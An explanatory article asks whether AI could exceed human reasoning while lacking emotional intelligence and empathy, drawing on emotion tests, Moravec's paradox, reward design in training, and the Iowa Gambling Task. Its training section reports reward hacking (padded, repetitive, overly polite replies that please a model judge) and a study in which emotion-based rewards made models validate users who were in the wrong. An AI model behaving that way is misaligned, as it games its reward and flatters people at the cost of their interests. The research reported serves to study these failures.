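# Could AI surpass most human intelligence while lacking emotional intelligence and empathy?

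## What does the claim mean?

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, use, understand and manage emotions in oneself and others. Empathy is a looser term that can mean understanding what someone else feels, sharing the feeling, or responding to it with kindness. A common view is that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass humans at reasoning and still lack both. Daniel Goleman (2025), whose 1995 bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* popularized the phrase, stated this view in a column for the consulting firm Korn Ferry. He wrote that AI's biggest limitation seemed to him to be "its lack of emotions".

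Goleman also argues that AI cannot replicate what he calls the social brain, the circuits through which two people in conversation pass emotion back and forth. He concludes that AI cannot replace leaders or people in other roles that depend on trust, caring and responsiveness to emotional nuance, such as doctors, teachers and therapists. This argument combines claims about having emotions, noticing them in others and caring about people. A doctor may do all three, but a machine with no emotions might still notice that a patient is frightened. The psychological studies Goleman cites, by Sigal Barsade at Yale, examine how a human team leader's bad mood spreads through a team. They do not test what AI systems can do with people.

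The systems in question today are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and its developers then usually train it further to be useful in conversation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ on which abilities count. *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, describes AGI as the point where AI can tackle any intellectual task a human can. Its introduction lists emotional awareness among the traits that AI still lacked, but all five experts in the article expected AGI to arrive eventually.

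### Emotional intelligence as an ability

The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the idea of emotional intelligence in 1990, and in 1997 they divided it into four "branches". In *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016) treat it as a mental ability, like verbal or spatial intelligence, that involves reasoning well about emotions and using them to think better.

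- Perceiving emotions: reading them correctly in faces, voices, posture and words, and in one's own body. Someone hears that a colleague's "no problem" came out flat.
- Using emotions to help thinking: matching the work to the mood. Someone saves the proofreading for a glum afternoon, since low spirits tend to suit detailed work and happiness tends to suit creative work.
- Understanding emotions: knowing what causes them, how they mix and what they turn into. A parent foresees that a child's disappointment over a cancelled trip will become anger by dinner time.
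- Managing emotions: steering feelings towards a goal. Someone waits an hour before answering a rude email, or calms a nervous friend before an exam.

Mayer, Salovey and Caruso (2008), in *Emotional intelligence*, illustrate all four abilities with one story. A young man visits a friend who lies unconscious in hospital after a car accident. He sees worry in the relatives' faces and notices that he feels fear and a guilty relief that the accident spared him. The relatives' anxiety draws his attention away from himself, and he uses the energy of his fear and relief to go and talk to them. He works out that their shock combines surprise with sadness. Then he steadies himself, asks the parents how they heard the news, and offers help.

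Much of that story concerns the young man's own feelings, and much of the model also concerns a person's own feelings. Its skills include identifying emotions in one's own physical state, staying open to unpleasant feelings, and generating an emotion in order to relate to someone else's experience. An AI without feelings could therefore have only part of emotional intelligence in the strict sense. It could recognize, understand and influence other people's emotions, and know which mood suits proofreading, but it couldn't use or manage moods of its own.

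Goleman uses "emotional intelligence" more broadly. In *An EI-Based Theory of Performance*, he sorts twenty workplace competencies into four clusters: self-awareness, self-management, social awareness and relationship management. The competencies include empathy, but also trustworthiness, conscientiousness, adaptability and "achievement drive", an optimistic striving to keep improving. Brackett et al. (2016) object that his 1995 book already included motivation, persistence and hope, which fall outside the strict definition of emotional intelligence.

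Some statistics support the objection. In a 2008 comparison by Mayer and colleagues, two self-report questionnaires from the broader tradition correlated at −0.57 and −0.70 with neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and distress. Their own ability test correlated with it at only −0.08. They conclude that such questionnaires largely measure personality under another name. Both camps have a stake in a test of their own. Goleman discloses that he helped design a workplace assessment, and Mayer, Salovey and Caruso receive royalties from their test. The ability definition is clearly easier to apply to a machine, though, because anyone with an answer key can check whether a language model tells frustration from guilt. It is harder to determine whether the model has achievement drive, which is a question about its motives.

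### Who decides the right answer?

The best-known ability test is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Its original version has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each branch. For instance, test-takers rate how much of an emotion a photographed face shows, or how well an action would handle a situation. In one item on understanding emotions, paraphrased here, they choose which feeling is most likely to lead to anger if it grows stronger and is combined with a sense of injustice. The options are frustration, guilt, melancholy and fatigue, and the best answer is frustration.

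Arithmetic questions have right answers that don't depend on opinion, but designers of emotional intelligence tests have had to choose whose judgment counts as correct. They first used general consensus, scoring each answer by the share of respondents who chose it, so an answer chosen by 75% earned 0.75. Critics replied that a majority might fail to recognise people with unusually high emotional intelligence, so the designers began scoring answers by the share of experts who chose them. *Measuring Emotional Intelligence With the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared 21 emotion researchers with 2,112 members of the public. The two groups endorsed many of the same answers, and the researchers agreed more closely with one another than the public did.

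Other designers have taken their answers from a theory of emotion, such as an account of which judgements about a situation produce which feelings, so the answer key is only as good as the theory. Designers can also ask the person whose feelings are in question, but this works for only some kinds of items, and individuals can react in odd ways. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes the revised test, which uses "veridical scoring". Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the research on each branch, marked every answer option, discussed their disagreements and dropped items that had no clear answer. This justifies the answer key better than a popular vote does, but it also removes the cases on which informed people still disagree, which are often the hard ones in ordinary life.

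Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, gave the older version of the test to 729 French-speaking Belgians. Across its sections, scores based on experts' answers and scores based on the majority's answers correlated at between 0.94 and 0.99, so using experts made little difference. The items were also too easy to distinguish among people of high ability. In the tasks on faces and pictures, the most common response was usually that the emotion was absent, so that answer earned top marks. Fiori and colleagues also raise the deeper problem that good emotion management depends on the person's goal. Suppressing anger after criticism from a boss is good management if the goal is to stay on good terms, but may be poor if the goal is to keep one's self-esteem.

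These weaknesses matter more when the test-taker is a machine. A language model has been trained extensively to predict what people would write, so its agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of insight than a person's would be. A test that can't distinguish good from excellent performance also can't show that a machine reads emotions better than the best humans do. Even for people, a high score indicates potential. Mayer and colleagues stress that someone who can solve emotional problems on paper may not do so in daily life. MSCEIT scores also correlate only modestly with measures of empathy, at about 0.20 to 0.35.

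### Three kinds of empathy

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why. Affective empathy is feeling something in response to another person's feelings. Empathic concern is wanting to help another person for their sake.

Suppose a friend has lost her job, and when someone asks how she is, she says "I'm fine" in a flat voice and quickly changes the subject. Cognitive empathy starts from the evidence. The 2016 paper on the ability model works through a similar question, whether a friend is sad, by listing the cues (a downturned mouth, slow movements, gloomy talk, a recent loss), asking what feeling each one suggests, and taking the feeling they have in common as the best guess. Here, the friend's words suggest she is fine, but the lost job, her voice and the change of subject suggest she isn't. Someone good at reading people would also consider that she may be more ashamed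 than sad, or frightened about the rent, or really fine because she hated the job.

Affective empathy is the emotion a listener feels in response to someone else's experience. When a man hears a friend's bad news about her job, his stomach may drop, or he may feel some of her gloom. He can respond this way without reading her feelings accurately. For example, he may feel mostly dread about his own job and mistake it for what she feels.

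He feels empathic concern, meaning that he wants things to go well for her. He drops the subject because she plainly does not want to discuss it over lunch, calls her on Thursday, and offers to read her applications. He would do this even if she never thanked him.

Recognizing someone's feelings, caring about them, and sharing their distress often go together in people, but they can occur separately. A swindler may recognize a woman's shame accurately and use it to sell her a worthless training course. A devoted but unperceptive friend may care about her a great deal and believe her when she says she is fine. Another friend may feel her distress so keenly that he avoids her for a month.

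### Four meanings of "AI lacks empathy"

Now suppose she types the same thing to a chatbot, saying she lost her job today and she's fine. Someone who says AI lacks empathy could be predicting any of four failures.

The AI may misread her, congratulate her on her attitude and move on. This is a lack of cognitive empathy. The relevant evidence is accuracy, meaning how often a system's reading matches an answer key or, better, what the person later says she felt. The difficulties with answer keys apply here too.

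The AI may recognise that she is upset but respond badly, for example by giving her a numbered plan for updating her CV. Testing for this requires replies from actual conversations. Researchers can measure perceived empathy, which is how far a recipient or observer judges a response to be empathic, whatever produced it, and they can follow what happens to the person afterwards. Existing systems can be better at recognising emotions than at responding to them. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2025, on emotional problems with fixed answers and in open dialogue. GPT-5 came second on the problems in both Chinese and English, but ninth and eighth respectively in the dialogue rankings, where it tended to validate the user briefly and then offer a menu of solutions. The rankings only compare models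 with one another, so they do not show whether a person would have done better.

A third possibility is that the AI feels nothing and so lacks affective empathy, which is the literal meaning of Goleman's sentence about emotions. Good replies are poor evidence against this, because a system that has learned from human writing can produce "I'm so sorry, that's awful" whether or not it feels anything. Researchers could get more relevant evidence by looking inside the system for functional emotions, which are internal states that have some of the effects emotions have in people, such as shifting priorities. They would still need a reason to think that such states come with feeling. Lv and colleagues start from the premise that language models lack subjective experience and therefore test only observable competence, so their results are not evidence for or against that premise.

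Lastly, the AI may not care about her. One warm reply shows very little about empathic concern either way. Better evidence is a pattern of choices, especially when what pleases her differs from what helps her. For example, she may want encouragement to send a furious message to her old employer, or the company behind the chatbot may profit from keeping her talking until three in the morning. A system that reliably acted for her good in such cases, even under pressure to do otherwise, would at least behave as a caring person does. People could still dispute whether its training had given it a motive that should be called care.

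Much of the disagreement about AI and empathy comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so. Goleman, for example, argues that because AI has no emotions, it cannot replace people in work that calls for trust and responsiveness. His argument works only if responding well requires feeling, or if patients and pupils want the feeling itself as well as a good response. Both premises are arguable, and neither follows from how language models work.

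### Surpassing most human intelligence

The other half of the claim is just as loose, since "most" can apply to abilities, to people or to tasks.

Many psychologists picture human intelligence as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top and eight to fifteen broad abilities beneath it, including working memory, verbal knowledge and visual-spatial processing. Mayer and colleagues argue that emotional intelligence is one of these broad abilities, citing a study in which 702 students took eight hours of tests and emotional intelligence fitted among the others. If they are right, an AI that beat people at every broad ability except emotional intelligence would have surpassed most human abilities. Such an AI is clearly conceivable, but it may never exist. In people, emotional intelligence correlates at around 0.60 with the other broad abilities after correction for measurement error, so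 large gaps are not the usual pattern. But that figure describes differences among people, and an AI that acquired its abilities in another way need not show the same pattern.

If "most" refers to people, the AI is compared with the typical person, so it might read emotions better than most people and still fall short of a good nurse. If it refers to tasks, the answer depends on how one counts tasks and how many of them involve dealing with other people. One of the experts in The Conversation said in 2023 that AI had already surpassed people in many tasks, and took human-level intelligence to mean proficiency across "enough" of the domains that humans master, which leaves open whether emotional skill is one of them. Under the stricter definition of AGI, which requires an AI to do any intellectual task a human can, an AI with a serious weakness in handling emotions would not qualify, provided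 that handling emotions counts as an intellectual task.

A single overall score would hide these differences. An ability profile, which compares a system with people on each ability separately, would show a weakness at reading or responding to emotion alongside strengths in mathematics or memory. It would not show whether the system feels anything or cares about anyone, because neither is an ability.

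## Why might AI become better at reasoning than at dealing with people?

People expect AI's abilities to be uneven partly because of an old observation about computers. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and it seems to extend to social skills. Computers could do long division before they could tell that someone was cross, which is the reverse of the order in which children learn these skills.

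### Moravec's paradox

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. The parts of the brain that handle perception and movement carry, in his words, "a billion years of experience", so seeing and walking work without conscious effort and feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he believed it feels hard because people haven't yet mastered it. This also suggests why programmers struggled to give machines the older skills. They had to write down the steps, and people can't list the steps of something they do unconsciously. For example, few people could write a rule for telling a polite laugh from a real one, though most can hear the difference.

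*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) argues that an old skill is hard for AI to reproduce only if it also made a large difference to survival or reproduction throughout that time, as seeing and moving did. Basic communication is old too, but Erdil thinks it faced little selection, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the others around it communicate badly. This fits the fact that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

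Erdil doesn't discuss emotional skills, but his conditions seem to fit some of them better than others. Noticing that a rival is angry is probably an ancient skill, and it would have helped an animal whether or not others had it. Finding the right words for a grieving colleague depends on language, which is recent. By this reasoning, machines should have more trouble reading emotion in faces and voices than writing comforting messages. As a rough test, Erdil also expects machines to take over a task sooner when there is a bigger gap between typical and excellent performers with the same training. People seem to differ a good deal in how well they comfort others, so comforting may be easier to automate than it looks. Erdil calls his whole account speculative.

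Others doubt that there is a paradox to explain. In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, with their difficulty for people plotted against their difficulty for machines. Researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are hard for one and easy for the other, so they appear to confirm the paradox. Emotional tasks could fall into all four groups. For example, people and machines can both easily see that "I'm furious" expresses anger, but both would struggle to know what would reconcile two brothers after twenty years.

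A more direct reply is that language models learn from examples, so nobody has to spell the skill out. Recognizing objects in pictures was once a standard illustration of Moravec's paradox. Narayanan notes that people stopped using it after neural networks that learned from large numbers of pictures improved dramatically around 2012. A language model can likewise learn from many conversations that "I'm fine" sometimes means the opposite. Moravec's paradox is therefore better at explaining why hand-written programs had poor social skills than at predicting what learning systems will do badly. That depends a lot on the examples and feedback they get.

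### What text leaves out

The friend in the previous section who lost her job said "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A transcript would leave out her voice, her face and everything the listener knew about her. People also leave much unsaid when they write to someone who knows them well. Many of the conversations an AI could learn the most from, such as those at a hospital bedside, never reach the internet. Those that do often leave out what happened next. A forum thread may contain forty pieces of advice to a man whose wife has left him but nothing about how he was a month later.

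Researchers have tried to fill the gap with counselling conversations that people have annotated. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data, rigid dialogues and poor performance in new situations among the weaknesses of that approach.

However, a large share of human writing is about feelings and motives. Novels describe what characters feel while they say something else, and diaries, letters and advice columns explain why people are hurt. A language model can learn from more accounts of bereavement than any person could hear. Current models also take in images and sound, so they can also learn from facial expressions and tone of voice.

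Sound and pictures solve only part of the problem. A recording of a flat voice doesn't include a record of what the speaker felt. If other people label the emotion, a model learns how listeners judge voices, including their mistakes, which is the same weakness that consensus scoring has. Shared history is also missing, because no amount of general training data contains the facts about one particular woman and her job. A system would need to remember its earlier conversations with her or read her messages, which depends more on product design and what she allows than on how intelligent the system is.

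### Feedback that a computer can check

The most persuasive argument for a split concerns how models improve after they have learned to predict text. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a high score, called the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can work out the reward by itself. A simplified version goes like this:

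1. The model receives a problem with a known answer and writes several attempts, say eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong attempt earns 0.
3. The procedure subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25.
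4. It adjusts the model so that the word choices in attempts with positive scores become more likely and those in attempts with negative scores become less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with another problem.

No person has to read the attempts, so developers can repeat the cycle a huge number of times. The model can also find methods that nobody showed it, because it is rewarded only for the result. The check is imperfect, since a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound argument, but flattery and a confident tone don't increase the reward.

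A consoling reply has no known answer to compare it with. The usual solution is to learn from human ratings:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give every reply a number that predicts the choices. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two numbers. Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means a chance of about 88%.
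4. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before, with the reward model's number in place of the automatic check.

The number predicts whether a rater will approve of a reply. The rater usually reads a message that someone else wrote, judges the reply on the spot, and never learns whether it would have helped. Training also tends to produce replies that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives examples from training with a small language model as the judge. The models being trained wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and became excessively polite. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.5, so better judges should reduce the problem, but they still have no correct answer to check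 replies against.

AI can advance quickly in fields where answers can be checked, as its scores on FrontierMath show. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in Tier 4, the hardest level, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a later score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new model of that name.

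The last score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because Epoch released a revised set of 43 Tier 4 problems in June 2026. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, although GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on the problems Epoch had withheld. These complications are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise. But it's unclear from the scores how much of the rise came from checkable rewards, since developers were also changing their models in other ways.

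This argument depends on whether a task gives quick, reliable feedback, not on whether it involves reasoning or dealing with people. Narayanan argues that an AI can't write millions of legal arguments and immediately learn which were good, as it can with chess moves. He therefore doubts that AI will soon be superhuman at reasoning in open-ended fields. The FrontierMath record came after his essay, but it involves problems with definite answers, where he would expect machines to do well.

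Some social questions also have definite answers. In many tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, the test-taker must say what a character believes after someone has moved an object without her knowledge. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports an attempt to train a small model on such questions by rewarding correct answers. The model learned quirks of the datasets, and its skill did not carry over even to new formats of the same task. A larger model might do better, but a model can evidently learn to pass the test from an answer key without gaining the ability. The gap that Lv and colleagues found between GPT-5's rankings on fixed-answer problems and in open dialogue is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

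### Substitutes for an answer key

Developers have looked for rewards that work more like the ones in mathematics. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" and describes a common substitute for verifiable rewards, in which another model scores each reply against a written list of criteria. A fixed list doesn't account for how a person's needs change during a conversation. Someone may want reassurance at first, then to feel understood, and only later advice, so advice that would deserve full marks in the tenth minute may be wrong in the first.

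Wang and colleagues, at Tencent, instead used simulated people. A language model plays a person with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. Training on 500 such scenarios raised a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on an emotional support benchmark, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The model largely kept its skill at mathematics and programming.

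That gain is much weaker evidence than the one on FrontierMath, though it looks as striking. The same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the simulated people in both training and testing, so the trained model may partly have learned which replies score well with DeepSeek-V3. The trained model's score rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1, in casual conversation, which it hadn't trained for. Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the score follows from set reasoning steps. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can check whether the answer is right. No program checked whether the replies made anyone feel better, because the people were simulated.

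*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined what a model learns from this reward. In the Tencent scenarios, 24.6% of the simulated people privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from zero to half, then tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Before training, the model sided with 34% of the posters whom readers had blamed. That rate rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of simulated people seeking validation. The increase was almost the same when posters explicitly asked the model to say if they were wrong.

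The trained models still distinguished blamed from blameless posters as well as before, but they sided with all posters more readily. The reward had therefore made their responses worse without impairing their judgement. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence for language models, didn't reveal the change. When the training included no validation-seekers, the model didn't shift in this way, which suggests that learning from emotional reactions isn't harmful in itself. These were small models, and a forum's vote is only a rough guide to who was wrong. Still, the experiment illustrates a general difficulty with rewarding people's reactions, because what pleases someone can differ from what helps them. The same difficulty arises in training for warmth.

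### Do the two abilities go together in people?

People who reason well also tend to do well on tests of emotional intelligence. The main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people score high or low. *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) compared models of test scores based on a single ability, separate but correlated abilities, or a general ability combined with more specific ones. It concluded that emotional intelligence can count as one of the broad abilities within intelligence, similar in standing to visual processing or fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) found further support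 with different tests and 830 people.

People can be much better at reasoning than at understanding emotions, even though both abilities belong to the same hierarchy. Emotional intelligence has a correlation of about 0.60 with other broad abilities (see the previous section). If scores follow a bell curve, about one in fifteen people who are two standard deviations above average at reasoning (about the 98th percentile) would be below average in emotional intelligence.

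Some clinical cases show a sharper separation between thinking and feeling. Some patients with damage to the front of the brain keep normal intelligence scores but lose emotional reactions and make ruinous choices. These cases inspired Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that good decisions depend on emotional signals from the body. People with psychopathic traits may understand what others feel but care little about it.

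Autism is a misleading example of reasoning without empathy, though writers often cite it as one. Autistic people vary widely in intelligence, from severe intellectual disability to exceptional ability. On average they score lower than non-autistic people on some tests of reading faces or inferring what others think, but many feel strong concern for others, and some find other people's distress overwhelming. Difficulty with cognitive empathy therefore does not imply a lack of empathic concern. Some researchers attribute part of the difference in emotional test scores to alexithymia, a difficulty identifying one's own feelings that many autistic people and some non-autistic people have.

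In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed the "double empathy" account, which holds that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. A non-autistic listener who mistakes a flat voice for indifference has also made an error, though standard tests rarely count it. Experiments on whether autistic people communicate better with one another than with non-autistic people have had mixed results, so it remains unclear how much of autistic people's social difficulty the account explains. Still, a test whose answer key treats non-autistic judgements as correct will record a mutual misunderstanding as one person's deficit.

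### From people to machines

A correlation between two abilities across people doesn't predict whether a machine with one will have the other. People who run fast also tend to be decent swimmers, partly because both sports depend on the fitness of the same heart and lungs. A motorcycle is faster than any runner but can't swim. The correlation depends on features that people share and that a machine powered by an engine doesn't have.

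A correlation shows whether people who score higher on one test tend to score higher on another. It doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall, so subtracting 50 points from everyone's emotional intelligence score would leave the correlation at 0.60. Even if the best reasoners in a group of machines were also the best at handling emotions, the whole group could still be far better than people at reasoning and far worse at handling emotions.

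Researchers can treat each AI model as a test-taker and measure how strongly scores on different tests correlate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) also found that models good at one test tended to be good at others. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 64% among models from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models specialized in reasoning.

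If training with checkable rewards pushed some abilities ahead of others, the figure should fall, as it did. But the later group contained only four models and the earlier one eight, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. He also notes that newer models are better at nearly everything and learn from overlapping data, which raises the correlations even if the tests don't draw on a common ability. None of the four tests measures emotional skill, so it might follow the general factor closely or hardly at all.

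*MARO* (2026) reports that models trained through social interaction with other AI agents improved at mathematics, and that more complex social settings produced larger gains. If learning also carries over from mathematics to dealing with people, then progress in fields where answers can be checked would also improve social skills somewhat, and the gap between the two would be smaller than the difference in feedback suggests.

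## Does high intelligence require emotion?

Some people argue that AI can't surpass people in general intelligence because good decisions require emotion and AI has none. On this view, a machine without emotions would choose too badly to count as highly intelligent, so even if training makes AI better at reasoning than at dealing with people, the gap can't keep growing.

The argument works only if "emotion" means the same thing throughout. The word can refer to a feeling, to a bodily reaction such as a racing heart, or to a functional emotion, which need not involve either. Evidence that decision-making requires one of these isn't evidence that it requires the others.

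### Patients who kept their intelligence

The best-known evidence that decisions need emotion comes from the brain-damaged patients mentioned in the previous section, who keep their intelligence but make ruinous choices. Their damage is to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the front of the brain, near the midline. *Emotion-based learning*, a review of research on decision-making, reports that these patients also do about as well as other people on various tests of planning and control. Yet they repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships and business agreements, and often lose careers and money as a result. These choices may seem rewarding at first, and the patients have trouble learning from earlier ones that went wrong.

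According to neurologist Damasio's somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis, the patients lack emotional signals that other people learn from experience. When a choice turns out badly, a person feels bad, and her brain learns to connect the feeling with that kind of outcome. When she later considers a similar choice, some of the feeling returns and discourages her from making it. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) quotes Damasio's comparison of a negative marker to "an alarm bell" and a positive one to "a beacon of incentive". For example, a man whose cousin asks for another loan may feel uneasy before he has added up the cousin's existing debts. Without the marker, he could know about every unpaid debt and still lend the money.

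Damasio allows that the brain can use an "as-if loop", in which it represents a bodily state without producing it. Because this representation can sometimes replace the bodily reaction in people, even his account gives little support to the idea that a decision-maker must have a body.

The patients are also weak evidence that high intelligence requires emotion, since their intelligence scores stayed normal. If Damasio is right, people need emotion to make choices whose consequences are uncertain, such as whom to trust with money. That would not show that they need it to prove theorems, or that a machine needs it at all.

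### A game with two bad decks

Bechara, Damasio and others at the University of Iowa devised a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task, to study such choices in a laboratory. Players receive $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and try to win as much as they can. Every card pays something, but some cards also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. The table combines the payoffs that Bechara and colleagues give with the frequency of losses in *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

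| Deck | Gain per card | Losses in ten cards | Total loss in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck B pay $1,000 but include one loss of $1,250, so the player ends $250 down. Ten cards from deck D pay only $500 but cost $250 in losses, so the player ends $250 up. Decks A and B lose an average of $25 per card, so 80 cards from them would use up the whole $2,000. They are tempting because every card pays twice as much, and only one in ten cards from deck B carries a loss.

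In an experiment published in 1997, the Iowa team measured players' sweating through the electrical conductance of their skin. Healthy players and patients both sweated more after they won or lost. The healthy players also began to sweat more in the five seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, and they gradually moved to the good decks. The patients didn't react in advance and kept going back to the bad decks. Several of them continued to choose the bad decks even after working out which ones they were.

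The team also paused the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it. On average, healthy players reported a hunch at around the 50th card and could explain the game at around the 80th. The researchers reported that these players began to favour the good decks before they had even a hunch, which suggested that bodily responses had guided their early choices.

### How much did the players know?

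In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the players had known more than they said. The Iowa team had simply asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player who half suspects deck B may not mention it in reply to such a broad question.

After the first 20 cards and then after every ten, Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck, estimated its payments and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stick with one. The researchers could then use each player's estimates to calculate the average return the player should expect from a deck. A player who thought that deck B paid $100 a card and lost $1,250 on one card in ten would expect to lose $25 per card on average (100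 − 1/10 × 1,250 = −25).

Starting at the 20th card, most players could identify a good deck every time the researchers asked. Maia and McClelland counted a deck as good if it had done well for that player so far, because the $100 decks are ahead early in the game. By this standard, players knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, and almost everyone who chose well could say which deck was better. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious markers aren't needed to explain the players' choices. They also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant.

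Bechara and colleagues replied that, under their hypothesis, an emotional signal helps people decide even when they also know the facts. The best evidence for this is patients who can name the bad decks and still choose them, but Maia and McClelland had tested no patients. They also hadn't measured skin conductance, so they couldn't show that healthy players lacked emotional signals.

Maia and McClelland (2005) offered a simpler explanation of the patients' behaviour. The $100 decks look better at first, so players learn to prefer them and must later reverse that preference, which damage to this region makes hard to do. They cite an experiment in which Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that those decks had no early advantage. The patients then played about as well as healthy people, although on Damasio's account they still lacked markers. The same explanation might cover some of their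 troubles outside the laboratory, since a dishonest business partner often seems like a good choice at first.

Bechara and colleagues had already argued that reversing a preference itself requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland think direct connections within the brain are a more likely route than signals that pass through the body, but they accept that their findings don't disprove the hypothesis. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* notes that its defenders can also cite brain imaging and drug experiments. The card game is still weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Bechara and colleagues themselves say that emotion can lead to bad decisions, and on some tasks, patients without normal emotional reactions choose better than healthy people.

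*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI models from 2024 and 2025 with 120 people on a version of the game with new wording and payoffs, so that the models couldn't simply recall it. All five models outscored the people, and most came close to the best strategies known. The models relied more on accumulated results than the people did, and stuck more consistently to whichever deck looked best.

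In another game, where players could see the odds, people bet more as the odds improved. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds and still earned the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro bet very cautiously and did worse than the people.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that playing well requires bodily responses such as sweaty palms. They don't show that a machine would run a business well, because real decisions rarely come with a hundred quick rounds of feedback. Li and colleagues also didn't check whether the models had internal states that served some of the functions of emotion.

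### Emotion as an interruption

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) offers a different argument for the importance of emotion that doesn't depend on bodies or brain damage. It replied to critics of early computer models of thought. One of them, the psychologist Ulric Neisser, had objected that human thinking always involves feelings and serves many motives at once, while programs pursued only one goal. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, thought that a theory of thought as information processing could include both feelings and multiple motives.

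He started from a mind that has many needs but can attend to only a few things at a time. It can put its goals in a queue and finish a letter before looking for lunch. This works as long as nothing is urgent. A pedestrian who finishes planning his lunch before he attends to a swerving lorry will be hit.

Such a mind therefore needs to notice anything urgent while it works on something else, and to be able to drop its current task in response. Simon identified emotion with this interruption. The trigger may be a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a thought, as when someone remembers that she left the oven on.

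Practice reduces the need for interruptions. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off conversation to watch the road, but an experienced cyclist can talk and ride at once. Simon used the same idea to explain why being around other people arouses so much emotion. Other people are the most active and least predictable part of a person's surroundings, so they cause the most interruptions. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can predict their behavior better.

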